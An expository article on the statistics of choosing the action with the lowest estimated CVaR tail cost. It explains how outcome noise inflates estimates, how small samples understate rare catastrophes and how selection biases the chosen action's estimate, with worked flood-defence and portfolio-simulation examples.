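# Choosing the action with the lowest estimated tail cost: when selection understates catastrophe risk and when noise overstates it

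## The decision problem and the three errors in it

Tail risk is the risk of rare and very costly outcomes, such as a dike breach or a market crash. To guard against them, an agent can estimate how bad the worst cases of each action would be and take the action with the lowest estimate. Investors, insurers and engineers make decisions this way, as do some reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. Some errors in these estimates make the chosen action look safer than it is, others make it look more dangerous, and the two kinds do not simply cancel.

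*Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2019) describes the problem in a form common in machine learning. An agent chooses among K actions. Each action i has a cost Xᵢ that varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent does not know the distribution of that cost. Each time it tries an action, it observes and records only that action's cost. From these records it computes an estimate Ĉᵢ of each action's true tail cost Cᵢ, which it cannot observe. It then takes the action with the lowest Ĉᵢ.

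### VaR and CVaR

"Tail cost" here means the average cost of an action over its worst outcomes. A level α between 0 and 1 sets how many outcomes count as the worst, so at α = 0.95 the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold at which this tail begins, which is the lowest amount that the cost stays at or below with probability α. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, tail VaR or mean excess loss, is the mean cost within the tail. CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level.

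Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that one minimisation yields both quantities:

CVaR_α(X) = min over t of { t + E[(X − t)₊] / (1 − α) }

The term (X − t)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds t, or zero if it does not. In this formula, t can be thought of as a reserve that the agent sets aside in advance, with a penalty rate of 1/(1 − α) on whatever it expects to need beyond that. Adding one euro to the reserve costs one euro and saves P(X > t)/(1 − α) in expected penalties. This saves more than it costs as long as P(X > t) is above 1 − α, so the best reserve is the VaR. With that reserve, the formula equals the VaR plus the average excess over it within the tail, which is the mean of the tail.

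Suppose a town must choose between a higher dike and a storage basin that takes in river water. Engineers simulate ten equally likely futures for each design and add up the construction and damage costs in millions of euros. The figures are invented. We set α to 0.8, so the tail is each design's two worst futures.

| Design | Cost in ten simulated futures, in ascending order | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
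|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dike | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10, 50 | 9.5 | 6 | 30 |
| Storage basin | 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 15, 18 | 11 | 12 | 16.5 |

For the dike, eight of the ten futures cost 6 or less, so the VaR is 6. The CVaR is the average of the two highest costs, 10 and 50, which is 30. The formula gives the same result. With a reserve of t = 6, the excesses are 4 and 44, so the expected excess over the ten futures is 4.8, and 6 + 4.8/0.2 = 30. A reserve of 4 gives 31.5 and a reserve of 20 gives 35, both higher.

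The level α sometimes splits an outcome. At α = 0.75 the tail holds two and a half futures, and the CVaR of the dike is (50 + 10 + half of 6)/2.5 = 25.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous distributions in 1999 and dealt with discrete ones in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) works through several such split cases. In small samples, the treatment of the outcome at the boundary matters a good deal. The estimator that Troop and colleagues use averages every observation at or above the estimated VaR. On the dike's ten futures at α = 0.8, that would include the 6 and give 22 instead of 30. The gap shrinks as the sample grows.

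### Why a cautious agent would use CVaR

In the table, the dike is better by both the mean and the VaR, and the basin is better only by the CVaR. The VaR does not depend on anything beyond the threshold. If the dike's worst future cost 500 instead of 50, its VaR would still be 6, but its CVaR would rise to 255. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of a trader who sells options far from the current price without holding the underlying asset. The trader usually keeps the premium but occasionally loses an enormous amount, which a VaR at the usual levels may not reflect. They suggest that the trader may prefer VaR because he does not pay such losses himself, while the firm's owner will probably want CVaR.

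Unlike VaR, CVaR never makes diversification appear to create risk, because the CVaR of two portfolios together cannot exceed the sum of their separate CVaRs. It is also convex in the decision whenever the cost is, which makes it far easier to minimise.

VaR and CVaR can lead to the same decision. For a normally distributed cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the VaR at α = 0.95 is about μ + 1.64σ and the CVaR about μ + 2.06σ, so among actions with equal means, both measures are lowest for the action with the smallest σ. The measures can disagree when the tails differ in shape, as they plausibly do for flood damage. *Design criteria for flood-defense structures based on probabilistic cost-benefit optimization* (2016) applied VaR and CVaR to simulated damage along the Choluteca River in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. The best scheme by these criteria was very different from the one with the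 highest average net present value.

CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on the outcomes the agent has seen least often. With a thousand records and α = 0.99, only ten fall in the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues report simulations by Yamai and Yoshiba in which CVaR estimates were less stable than VaR estimates at the same level, especially for heavy-tailed costs. But they object to comparing the two measures at the same level, because that level refers to different parts of the distribution for each. In one credit-risk example, CVaR at 0.95 equalled VaR at 0.99.

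Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020) show in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* that if the costs can follow any distribution, a procedure that must identify the lowest-CVaR action with a guaranteed probability of being right needs infinitely many samples on average. This is because an extreme enough cost can make the CVaR arbitrarily large while rarely appearing in the data. The same task can be solved for VaR without restricting the distributions. For CVaR, the agent has to limit how heavy the tails can be by assuming a bound on the average of |X| raised to some power above 1. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound is difficult to infer from a sample.

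### Where noise enters

Even with plenty of records, an agent rarely sees true costs, as flood damage estimates show. The usual model takes each class of object, such as houses or companies, and multiplies the number of flooded objects by a maximum damage per object and by a fraction that depends on water depth, given by a depth-damage curve. Wagenaar, de Bruijn and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty in flood damage estimates and its potential effect on investment decisions*, separate two kinds of error in this calculation. An individual house may suffer more or less damage than the model's average house, but these deviations largely cancel over many houses. The depth-damage curve may also be wrong, because it rests on a handful of past floods elsewhere, and including more houses does not reduce that error.

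Wagenaar and colleagues simulated one dike breach near Bemmel, in the Netherlands, 10,000 times. Each run drew a damage model from a library of published ones and then drew variation among houses and companies. The average damage was €16 billion, with a standard deviation of €5.6 billion. The results clustered in separate peaks that corresponded to the damage models. Because the flooded area had around 300,000 inhabitants, the variation among houses and companies averaged out, while the disagreement between models remained in full. Across their tests, they put the uncertainty at a factor of 2 to 5.

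The same division applies to an agent that compares actions, except that the unit is now a whole outcome, such as one simulated flood, instead of a house. In its simplest form, the recorded cost of outcome j under action i is

Yᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ + uᵢ

where Xᵢⱼ is the true cost. The term eᵢⱼ is *outcome noise*: error in the recorded or predicted cost of a single outcome, with a fresh value for each one. House-level deviations that have not cancelled within one flood belong here. The term uᵢ is *action-wide error*, which all the outcomes of one action share and which more samples of that action do not average away. A faulty damage curve is of this kind, although it would usually scale the damages instead of adding a constant.

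The two terms affect a tail cost differently. Adding a constant uᵢ to every outcome shifts the estimated CVaR by exactly uᵢ. Outcome noise changes the shape of the recorded distribution, and a larger sample only reproduces that altered shape more accurately. An average over all outcomes doesn't have this problem, because noise with a mean of zero averages out as the sample grows.

An action-wide error can change the choice only if it differs between actions. If the town's engineers overstate the tail cost of both designs by €5 million, the ranking does not change. But using the same damage model for every design does not guarantee equal errors. Wagenaar and colleagues found that estimates from different damage models vary much more for shallow floods than for deep ones. A design that permits frequent shallow flooding therefore has a different error from one that floods rarely but deeply.

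### Three separate questions

*Bias* here always means estimated minus true tail cost, so a negative bias means that the agent underestimates the risk. Costs are positive numbers, and lower is better. In work on returns or rewards, the agent takes the maximum instead, and the signs reverse.

Discussions of biased risk estimates often run together three things that can come apart:

- *Is the reported number too low?* The relevant quantity is the **net bias**, the estimated minus the true tail cost of the chosen action, with all effects included. In a single case this difference is merely an error; the bias is its average over many repetitions with fresh data.
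- *Did the agent choose the wrong action?* **Regret** measures this: the true tail cost of the chosen action minus the lowest true tail cost available. It is zero when the choice is right and can never be negative.
- *How bad is the true tail of what the agent chose?* This is the tail cost that the agent will live with, whatever it believed beforehand.

The reported tail cost equals the lowest true tail cost available, plus the regret, plus the error in the estimate for the chosen action. It can therefore match the lowest true tail cost even when the choice is poor, if the estimate for the chosen action is too low by the amount of the regret.

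Suppose the ten futures in the table above make up the true distribution, so the true tail costs are 30 for the dike and 16.5 for the basin. Four sets of estimates of these costs lead to four different situations.

| Estimate for dike | Estimate for basin | Choice | Estimated minus true | Regret | True tail cost of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25 | basin | +8.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 10.5 | basin | −6 | 0 | 16.5 |
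| 30 | 34 | dike | 0 | 13.5 | 30 |
| 15 | 16.5 | dike | −15 | 13.5 | 30 |

If the estimates are 30 and 34, the town chooses the wrong design, although its estimate for that design is exactly right. If they are 24 and 10.5, it chooses the right design but underestimates the tail cost by more than a third. If the town could not survive a loss above €10 million, even the right design would leave it at risk of ruin.

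*The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses the difference between a misleading number and a bad decision. An agent may make the best decision its information allows and still value it too favourably, because it selected an option that looked good. The misleading number is itself harmful when someone uses it to set a reserve or an insurance premium, or to decide whether to go ahead at all.

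The cost of an error also need not be proportional to its size. Wagenaar and colleagues calculated the loss from designing a Dutch dike segment for the wrong amount of flood damage. They measured investment plus expected damage, not a tail cost, but the same logic applies to tail costs. Planning for €18 billion when the truth is €15 billion cost nothing, to the nearest €0.1 million. Planning for €8 billion when the truth is €25 billion cost €12.2 million, and the reverse mistake cost €5.5 million. On average, underestimates were about twice as expensive as overestimates, because a little extra height greatly lowers the probability of flooding.

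### The three biases

*Inflation* is the positive bias that outcome noise adds to an estimated tail cost by spreading out the recorded costs, which makes the worst of them look worse. *Small-sample shortfall* is a negative bias that is present before any choice, because a tail cost estimated from few outcomes tends to miss the rarest and costliest ones. *Selection bias*, or the optimizer's curse, is the negative bias that comes from choosing the action with the lowest estimate, since that action is disproportionately likely to be one whose estimate is too low.

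## How noise in single outcomes inflates an estimated tail

Even when outcome noise averages out over all of an action's records, it usually inflates the estimated tail, because an outcome is more likely to land among the worst records when its error makes it look worse. Small samples tend to understate the tail, which works against this inflation when there are few records.

The town's dike is a small example. Its ten futures cost 4 (six times), 5, 6, 10 and 50, so its true CVaR at α = 0.8 is 30. Suppose the engineers' figure for each future is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Each future then has two equally likely records, and the tail consists of the worst four of the twenty: 53, 47, 13 and 9. Their mean is 30.5. The 9 recorded for the future that costs 6 has displaced the 7 recorded for the future that costs 10. For the basin, the worst four records are 21, 18, 15 and 15,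 so the CVaR rises from 16.5 to 17.25. Errors of ±1 would change neither CVaR, because they are too small to move any future into or out of the tail.

### Why mean-zero noise cannot lower CVaR

Let X be the true cost of an outcome and Y = X + e the recorded cost. The proof assumes only that E[e | X] = 0, meaning that the errors average zero at every level of true cost, not just across all outcomes. The noise may otherwise have any distribution, and it may be larger for high-cost outcomes than for low-cost ones.

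For a fixed reserve t, the excess (x − t)₊ is a convex function of the cost x: it is flat up to t and rises from there. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. At a given true cost X, the recorded cost averages X, so

E[(X + e − t)₊ | X] ≥ (X − t)₊

Averaging both sides over X gives E[(Y − t)₊] ≥ E[(X − t)₊] for every t. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, each reserve therefore costs at least as much under Y as under X. The minimum cost is also at least as high under Y, so CVaR_α(Y) ≥ CVaR_α(X). The two CVaRs are equal if the noise never moves an outcome across the VaR.

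Noise of this kind turns the true distribution into a wider one with the same mean, which Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) called a *mean-preserving spread*. *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026) uses the same ordering in the other direction and notes that every risk-averse agent prefers the narrower of two such costs. Under standard regularity conditions, law-invariant coherent risk measures never assign the wider distribution a lower risk. These measures depend only on the distribution of the cost and satisfy a short list of axioms, one of which is that the risk of two combined costs never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Replacing CVaR with another measure from this family therefore doesn't remove the inflation.

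### Pooling several distributions

A similar argument applies when an agent mixes distributions. Suppose the cost comes from distribution A with probability w and from distribution B otherwise. For any reserve t, the cost of the reserve under the mixture is the weighted average of its costs under A and B. The agent has to choose one t for both, and this cannot give a lower average than choosing the best t for each, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves this for any finite number of distributions and contrasts it with the better-known result for portfolios, that holding half of each of two risky positions gives a CVaR no higher than the average of their CVaRs. Tossing a coin to decide which position to hold gives a CVaR at least as high as that average.

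This matters when an agent has several models of the same action. Suppose one damage model overestimates the dike's cost by 4 in every future and another underestimates it by 4. An engineer who uses one model throughout will report a CVaR of 34 or 26, which average to the true 30. An engineer who picks a model at random for each simulated flood and pools the results, as Wagenaar and colleagues did for Bemmel, will report 31, because redrawing the model turns an action-wide error into outcome noise. The engineer may want to include the extra 1, since not knowing which model is right is itself a risk, but the result then no longer estimates the dike's true tail cost.

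### The size of the inflation for normal costs

Let the true cost be normal with standard deviation σ, and let the noise be normal, independent of it and have standard deviation s. Variances of independent quantities add, so the recorded costs have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²). The CVaR of a normal cost is its mean plus k standard deviations, with k = φ(z)/(1 − α), where z is the standard normal quantile at α and φ the standard normal density. It follows that

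inflation = k(√(σ² + s²) − σ)

The factor k is about 2.06 at α = 0.95 and 2.67 at α = 0.99. With σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Noise s | Inflation at α = 0.95 | Inflation at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 3.29 |

When the noise is small, the inflation is about ks²/(2σ), so halving the noise cuts the inflation to about a quarter. Once the noise is much larger than the true variation, the inflation grows almost in proportion to s.

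Equal noise inflates the estimated tail cost more for steadier actions, because the difference √(σ² + s²) − σ shrinks as σ grows. Suppose a steady action has mean cost 1.8 and σ = 1, and a more variable one has mean cost 0 and σ = 2. At α = 0.95 their true tail costs are 3.86 and 4.13, so the steady action is better. With noise of s = 1 in both, the estimates approach 4.72 and 4.61 as the records accumulate. The agent then picks the variable action, with a regret of 0.26, and more data of the same quality will not correct the mistake.

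### Noisy prices in simulated portfolios

Banks encounter outcome noise when they simulate the risk of portfolios of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices. Gordy and Juneja (2008) worked out its effect in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*. An outer simulation draws possible states of the market at a future date. The loss in each state depends on what the bank's contracts would be worth there, which is an expectation over later cashflows. Where no formula for that value exists, the bank estimates it by running an inner simulation of N cashflow paths for each position and taking the average. The resulting pricing error has mean zero given the scenario, as the proof requires, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/N. Adding outer scenarios does not reduce this variance.

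Let p be the probability that the true loss exceeds an amount u, and p_N the same probability for the simulated loss. (Gordy and Juneja write α for this probability.) Their expansion is

p_N = p + θ/N + smaller terms, with θ = −Θ′(u) and Θ(u) = ½ f(u) v(u)

Here f is the density of the true loss, and v(u) is the variance of the single-path pricing error, averaged over scenarios whose true loss is u. If v is constant, θ equals −½ v f′(u), which is positive wherever the density falls as losses grow. Pricing errors move some scenarios from just below u to above it, and others from just above u to below it. Where the density is falling, more scenarios lie just below u than just above, so more cross upward than downward.

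Gordy and Juneja expect this upward bias for the large losses and the distributions that occur in practice, because adding noise produces a mean-preserving spread. The expected excess over u equals the area under the curve of exceedance probabilities beyond u. Noise cannot reduce that area for any u, so the noisy curve cannot stay below the true one at every loss beyond u. Unless the two curves cross infinitely often, the noisy probability is at least as high as the true one beyond some loss level.

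For CVaR, the leading term of the inflation is Θ(VaR)/((1 − α)N). The working paper's final line omits the division by 1 − α, although the preceding step includes it. In the normal case the term reduces to kv/(2σN), which agrees with the small-noise approximation above. The term cannot be negative, because Θ cannot be, and it depends only on the amount of noise and the number of outcomes around the threshold. The same error of ±3 raised the basin's CVaR more than the dike's because the basin has more futures close to its threshold.

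Broadie, Du and Moallemi, in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, credit Lee (1998) and Lee and Glynn (2003) with the first analysis of this problem. Gordy and Juneja derived the same formulas as Lee for loss probabilities and VaR under different assumptions, and added the result for CVaR. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, start from the expansion and smooth out the jump at the loss threshold. This reduces the computation needed for a given accuracy but, as they point out, leaves the bias unchanged.

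#### How many inner paths are enough

Gordy and Juneja illustrate their results with a portfolio of 100 similar positions. Its true loss is normal with variance 1.09, and a single inner path per position adds a pricing error with variance 1. The closed-form expressions for this example give the following values for a loss that the bank truly exceeds 1% of the time, and for the CVaR at α = 0.99:

| Inner paths N | Probability of exceeding the loss | CVaR |
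|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65% | 3.85 |
| 8 | 1.38% | 2.94 |
| 32 | 1.09% | 2.82 |
| No pricing error | 1.00% | 2.78 |

The first-order term θ/N differs from the true bias in the probability by about 6% at N = 8 and by less than 17% at N = 2.

The bank should not try to remove the inflation entirely, because each inner path uses computing time that could go to another outer scenario. Gordy and Juneja minimise the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. The best number of inner paths per scenario, N, then grows with the cube root of the budget, while the number of outer scenarios grows with the square of that cube root. If the budget grows 64-fold, the best N only quadruples. With a budget of 1,024 inner paths in total, the best split has fewer than 6 paths per scenario and more than 165 scenarios.

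Larger portfolios need even fewer paths, because independent pricing errors cancel across positions. In one comparison, the best N was about 23 for 100 positions. It fell below 6 when Gordy and Juneja tripled both the portfolio and the budget, and below 2 when they multiplied both by ten. This cancellation depends on running a separate inner simulation for each position, because errors from shared paths tend to move together and cancel less.

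Risk and Ludkovski (2018), in *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement*, are much more wary of small inner samples than Gordy and Juneja, warning that sampling every scenario only a handful of times leads to "disastrous estimates". The two positions are compatible because the error from small inner samples depends on the variance of the noise relative to that of the true losses. In Gordy and Juneja's large portfolios, most of the noise averages out in the total. Risk and Ludkovski consider cashflows whose noise is skewed and large relative to the differences between scenarios.

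#### The jackknife correction

The 1/N form of the bias makes it possible to cancel most of it. In the jackknife, the bank divides the N inner paths into I equal groups. It computes the estimate once from all the paths, and then I more times, leaving out a different group each time. The estimates from the smaller sets have a bias that is larger by a factor of I/(I − 1). The combination

I × (full estimate) − (I − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out estimates)

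therefore removes the θ/N term. With two groups, this is twice the full estimate minus the average of the two half-sample estimates.

In the example with N = 32, the bias of the loss probability is 9.04 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The jackknife brings it to −0.29 basis points with two groups and −0.15 with 32. But it also raises the standard deviation of the output for a single scenario from 0.104 to 0.128 with two groups and to 0.606 with 32. Gordy and Juneja therefore recommend two groups. They develop the method for loss probabilities and say that parallel versions would work for VaR and CVaR. The normal formula supports this for CVaR, since with eight inner paths the two-group combination would reduce the inflation from 0.155 to about 0.008.

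They also propose a way to save computing time that also reduces the bias. The bank first runs a few inner paths for each scenario and stops if the provisional loss is far below the threshold. Some abandoned scenarios would have ended up above the threshold, so stopping early lowers the estimated probability. With one initial path and a maximum of 32, the example needed an average of 6.24 paths per scenario, and the bias was −0.4 basis points.

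### Errors that hide the tail

The proof fails if the errors do not average zero at each true cost. A model that predicts the mean is a common source of such errors. A model that minimises squared error learns to output the average cost given its inputs, M = E[X | inputs], so the true cost is M plus a remainder that averages zero given M. The proof then applies with the true cost and the prediction swapped, so the CVaR of the predictions cannot exceed the true CVaR.

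Suppose the engineers' model cannot tell the four worst futures of each design apart and predicts their average for all four. The estimated CVaR is then 17.75 instead of 30 for the dike and 14 instead of 16.5 for the basin. If the model cannot tell any of the futures apart, it predicts each design's overall mean in every future, and the estimated CVaR is 9.5 for the dike and 11 for the basin. The town would then choose the dike, with a regret of 13.5.

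For normal costs, a model that explains a share R² of the variance gives predictions with a standard deviation of Rσ, so their CVaR is too low by k(1 − R)σ. With σ = 1 and α = 0.95, a model that explains 64% of the variance understates the CVaR by 0.41. The model's errors average zero over all outcomes, but its predictions are too low on average when the true cost is high and too high when it is low.

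Whether averaging hides risk depends on which cost the agent cares about. The bank wants to know what its portfolio will be worth on a certain date. That value is an average over later cashflows, so variation between inner paths is noise. For an agent that bears the cashflows themselves, that variation is part of the risk, and averaging would hide some of the tail.

Methods that smooth out noise can also smooth out real variation. Risk and Ludkovski replace the separate inner averages with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value in each scenario partly from neighbouring ones. For CVaR, they use the model's best estimate in every scenario. They also describe an alternative that takes more computation: draw many sets of values from the model, compute the risk measure for each set and average the results. Because CVaR is convex in the costs, using the best estimates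 never gives a higher CVaR than averaging over draws. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, point out that regression and similar substitutes for the inner simulation introduce modelling errors, and that the resulting bias sometimes persists however large the simulation. They avoid such models by reusing one set of inner paths for all scenarios with suitable weights, and the bias of their estimate falls in proportion to the computing effort.

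Recorded costs can also be less extreme than the true costs. If the town's damage model caps losses at €20 million, the dike's worst future is recorded as 20 instead of 50. Its CVaR is then 15, below the basin's 16.5, so the town wrongly chooses the dike. A milder distortion scales every deviation from the mean by a factor b below 1 and adds independent noise with standard deviation s. For normal costs, the recorded standard deviation is then √(b²σ² + s²), which can be smaller or larger than σ. With σ = 1 and b = 0.8, noise of s = 0.5 makes the CVaR 0.12 too low at α = 0.95. At s = 0.6 the two errors cancel, and above that the estimate is too high.

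#### VaR can move either way

Even noise that meets the proof's condition can lower VaR. Gordy and Juneja's leading term for the VaR bias is θ/(N f(VaR)), and θ is negative if the density is rising at the threshold or if the noise grows fast enough with the loss. Risk and Ludkovski say that nobody can tell the direction of the bias in a simulated VaR without knowing some details of the distribution. They cite Kim and Hardy's *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, which uses the bootstrap, a method of resampling the data, to correct simulation bias in both VaR and CVaR.

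Noise can lower the VaR when a disaster always costs about the same. Suppose an action costs nothing with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3. At α = 0.8, both the VaR and the CVaR are 20. With equally likely errors of ±3, the recorded cost is 23 or 17 with probability 0.15 each, and at most 3 otherwise. The VaR falls to 17, while the CVaR rises to 21.5. An agent that switches from CVaR to VaR may therefore replace an upward bias with one whose direction it doesn't know.

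### Yes/no catastrophe labels

Many records of disasters show only whether a catastrophe occurred, without any amounts. Errors in these labels cannot have mean zero given the truth, because they can only be upwards when nothing happened (a false alarm) and downwards when a catastrophe did (a miss). The mean-preserving-spread argument therefore does not apply, and the direction of the bias depends on the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and how rare the event is.

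Suppose catastrophes occur in 0.1% of cases, the labels raise a false alarm in 1% of the harmless cases, and they miss 10% of the real catastrophes. The estimated rate is

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089

or about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Only about one in twelve of the flagged cases is real. The misses hardly matter, because there are so few catastrophes to miss. For the estimate to come out too low, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.01%.

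An agent that knows both error rates can solve this equation for the true rate, but the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the actual false-alarm rate is 1.1% of harmless cases and the agent assumes 1%, its corrected estimate is 0.21%, more than double the true rate.

False alarms can also make a dangerous action indistinguishable from a safe one. Suppose that each catastrophe costs €100 million and all other cases cost nothing. If a catastrophe has probability p, the CVaR in millions of euros is 100p/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 100. At α = 0.99, the tail cost is €10 million for an action with a true catastrophe rate of 0.1% and €50 million for one with a rate of 0.5%. With the error rates above, the labelled rates are 1.09% and 1.45%. Both exceed 1%, so flagged cases fill the whole 1% tail and both estimates are €100 million.

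At lower values of α the estimates differ again, and the two actions stay in the correct order if the labels have the same error rates for both. Unequal error rates may reverse that order. For example, if the labels give false alarms in only 0.5% of the harmless cases under the more dangerous action, its estimated rate is 0.95%, and it looks safer than the other action, whose true risk is a fifth as large.

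## How small samples understate a rare tail

An action's estimated CVaR is too low on average even when every recorded cost is exact and the agent has no other action to choose. With the town's dike, one of the ten equally likely futures costs 50 and the others cost at most 10. Suppose the engineers can run only five simulations, each an independent draw from these futures. At α = 0.8, the estimated CVaR is the highest of the five recorded costs. In 59% of such samples, the future that costs 50 never comes up, so the estimate is at most 10. Over all samples, the estimate averages 24.8, while the true CVaR is 30. For the basin, the estimate averages 15.0 and the true CVaR is 16.5.

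### Why the average is too low

Let G(t) be the total cost of a reserve t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and Ĝ(t) the same quantity computed from a sample. For a reserve fixed in advance, Ĝ(t) is right on average. But the agent doesn't know the best reserve, so it uses whichever one has the lowest cost in the sample at hand. In every sample, this fitted reserve costs no more than any fixed one, so

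E[min over t of Ĝ(t)] ≤ min over t of E[Ĝ(t)] = min over t of G(t) = CVaR_α(X)

If the engineers knew that the dike's true VaR is 6 and kept t = 6, their estimate from five simulations would be 6 plus the sum of the excesses over 6. This estimate would average exactly 30. A sample with two futures at 50 and none at 10 would give 94. The fitted reserve gives only 50 for the same sample, which removes part of the overestimates that would have balanced the underestimates.

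The argument holds even if the records depend on one another, as long as each has the right distribution. Kim and Hardy reach the same conclusion from a general bound on averages of ordered records. VaR estimates, by contrast, can be biased in either direction. When Kim and Hardy estimated the VaR of an option at α = 0.99 from 200 simulations, the lower of the two records at the threshold was 7.6% too low on average and the upper one was 4.7% too high.

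### The size of the shortfall

Suppose the cost has a density f that is continuous and positive at the VaR, q. Near q, the curve G is roughly a parabola with its lowest point at q and a curvature of f(q)/(1 − α). The sample curve Ĝ has about the same curvature, but at q its slope is

1 − (share of records above q)/(1 − α)

With n independent records, this slope averages zero and has variance α/((1 − α)n). A parabola with slope s and curvature c at some point has its minimum s²/(2c) below its height there. Since Ĝ(q) is right on average, the bias is the average of that drop:

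bias ≈ −½ × α/((1 − α)n) × (1 − α)/f(q) = −α/(2n f(q))

*Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk* (Gribkova, Su and Wang, 2026) proves that this is the leading term and that the rest of the bias shrinks faster than 1/n. For a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and the formula gives −α/(2n), while Kim and Hardy's exact answer is −α/(2(n + 1)).

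For normal costs, the leading term of the shortfall is about 4.6σ/n at α = 0.95 and 18.6σ/n at α = 0.99. With 100 records, these are 0.05σ and 0.19σ. At α = 0.99 the tail is then a single record, and the exact shortfall is 0.16σ.

Kim and Hardy simulated three kinds of cost. The first two are payouts on a ten-year put option, which pays when an asset ends below an agreed price. The asset follows a lognormal model in one version and switches between a calm and a turbulent regime in the other. The third cost has a heavier, Pareto-type tail. They drew 20,000 samples of each size at α = 0.95 and 10,000 at α = 0.99. All figures are percentages of the true CVaR.

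| Cost | Bias, α = 0.95, n = 200 | Bias, α = 0.95, n = 1,000 | Standard deviation, α = 0.95, n = 200 | Bias, α = 0.99, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option, lognormal | −2.7 | −0.5 | 16.9 | −4.8 |
| Option, two regimes | −2.1 | −0.4 | 12.7 | −3.9 |
| Pareto-type | −1.3 | −0.3 | 18.0 | −5.9 |

For the Pareto-type cost with 200 records, the leading term predicts −1.4% at α = 0.95 and −5.8% at α = 0.99. It is accurate here even at α = 0.99, where the tail contains only two records.

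In all these cases the estimates vary from sample to sample by much more than the bias, which limits what a correction can achieve. A bootstrap correction draws new samples from the recorded one, with replacement, and computes the CVaR of each. On average these CVaRs lie below that of the original sample, and the agent adds the gap to its estimate. Kim and Hardy proved that this moves the estimate in the right direction. For the lognormal option with 200 records, the correction removed almost all the bias, but the root mean squared error rose from 17.1% to 17.3% because the correction is noisy.

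#### What makes it severe

The leading term grows as the sample shrinks and as the density at the VaR falls. Raising α usually lowers that density, because it moves the threshold further into the tail. Gribkova and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the shortfall, which is roughly twice the leading term for smooth densities. To use the leading term or the bound, an agent has to estimate the density from the same few records. In Gribkova and colleagues' simulations with Pareto costs, the estimated leading term could be far off with 100 or 300 records. The estimated bound sometimes fell below the true shortfall in small samples, but consistently exceeded it with more than 500 records.

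Gribkova and colleagues show that counting the record at the boundary in full, when only part of it belongs to the tail, makes the bias even more negative. Kernel estimators are also biased downward, because they smooth the records first, which brings in costs from below the threshold.

#### Why no estimator is unbiased

Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2009) had already derived a closed form for the leading bias term in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE*. They also proved that no nonparametric estimator of CVaR, meaning one that does not assume a particular family of distributions, is unbiased.

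Suppose the cost is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. As in the example of the catastrophe labels, its CVaR is p/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1. The probability of each possible set of n independent records is a polynomial in p, so the expected value of any estimator that uses those records is also a polynomial in p. As p increases, CVaR rises in a straight line and then stays flat at 1, which no polynomial can do. No estimator can therefore be right on average for every p.

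### A catastrophe that is missing from the records

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs €100 million, and otherwise costs nothing. The agent has 50 independent records of the action. There is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them contains a catastrophe, in which case the agent estimates the tail cost as zero.

| Catastrophes in 50 records | Probability | Estimated rate | Estimated CVaR, α = 0.95 (€ million) | Estimated CVaR, α = 0.99 (€ million) |
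|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 2% | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4% | 80 | 100 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 6% or more | 100 | 100 |
| *Average* | | 1% | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| *Truth* | | 1% | 20 | 100 |

The estimated rate is unbiased, but if the true rate is 1%, no sample of 50 records can give exactly that estimate. About 60% of samples contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of zero, while the rest give an estimate of at least 2%. The errors become more lopsided as the event becomes rarer. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 95% of samples contain no catastrophe, and the other 5% give an estimate at least twenty times too high. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, an agent needs a number of records equal to about three divided by the event's probability, or roughly 300 records for a 1% event.

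At α = 0.95, the estimated CVaR is almost unbiased too, because only the rare samples with three or more catastrophes reach the €100 million ceiling. At α = 0.99, the true CVaR is at the ceiling, so no estimate can be too high, and the average estimate is 60% too low.

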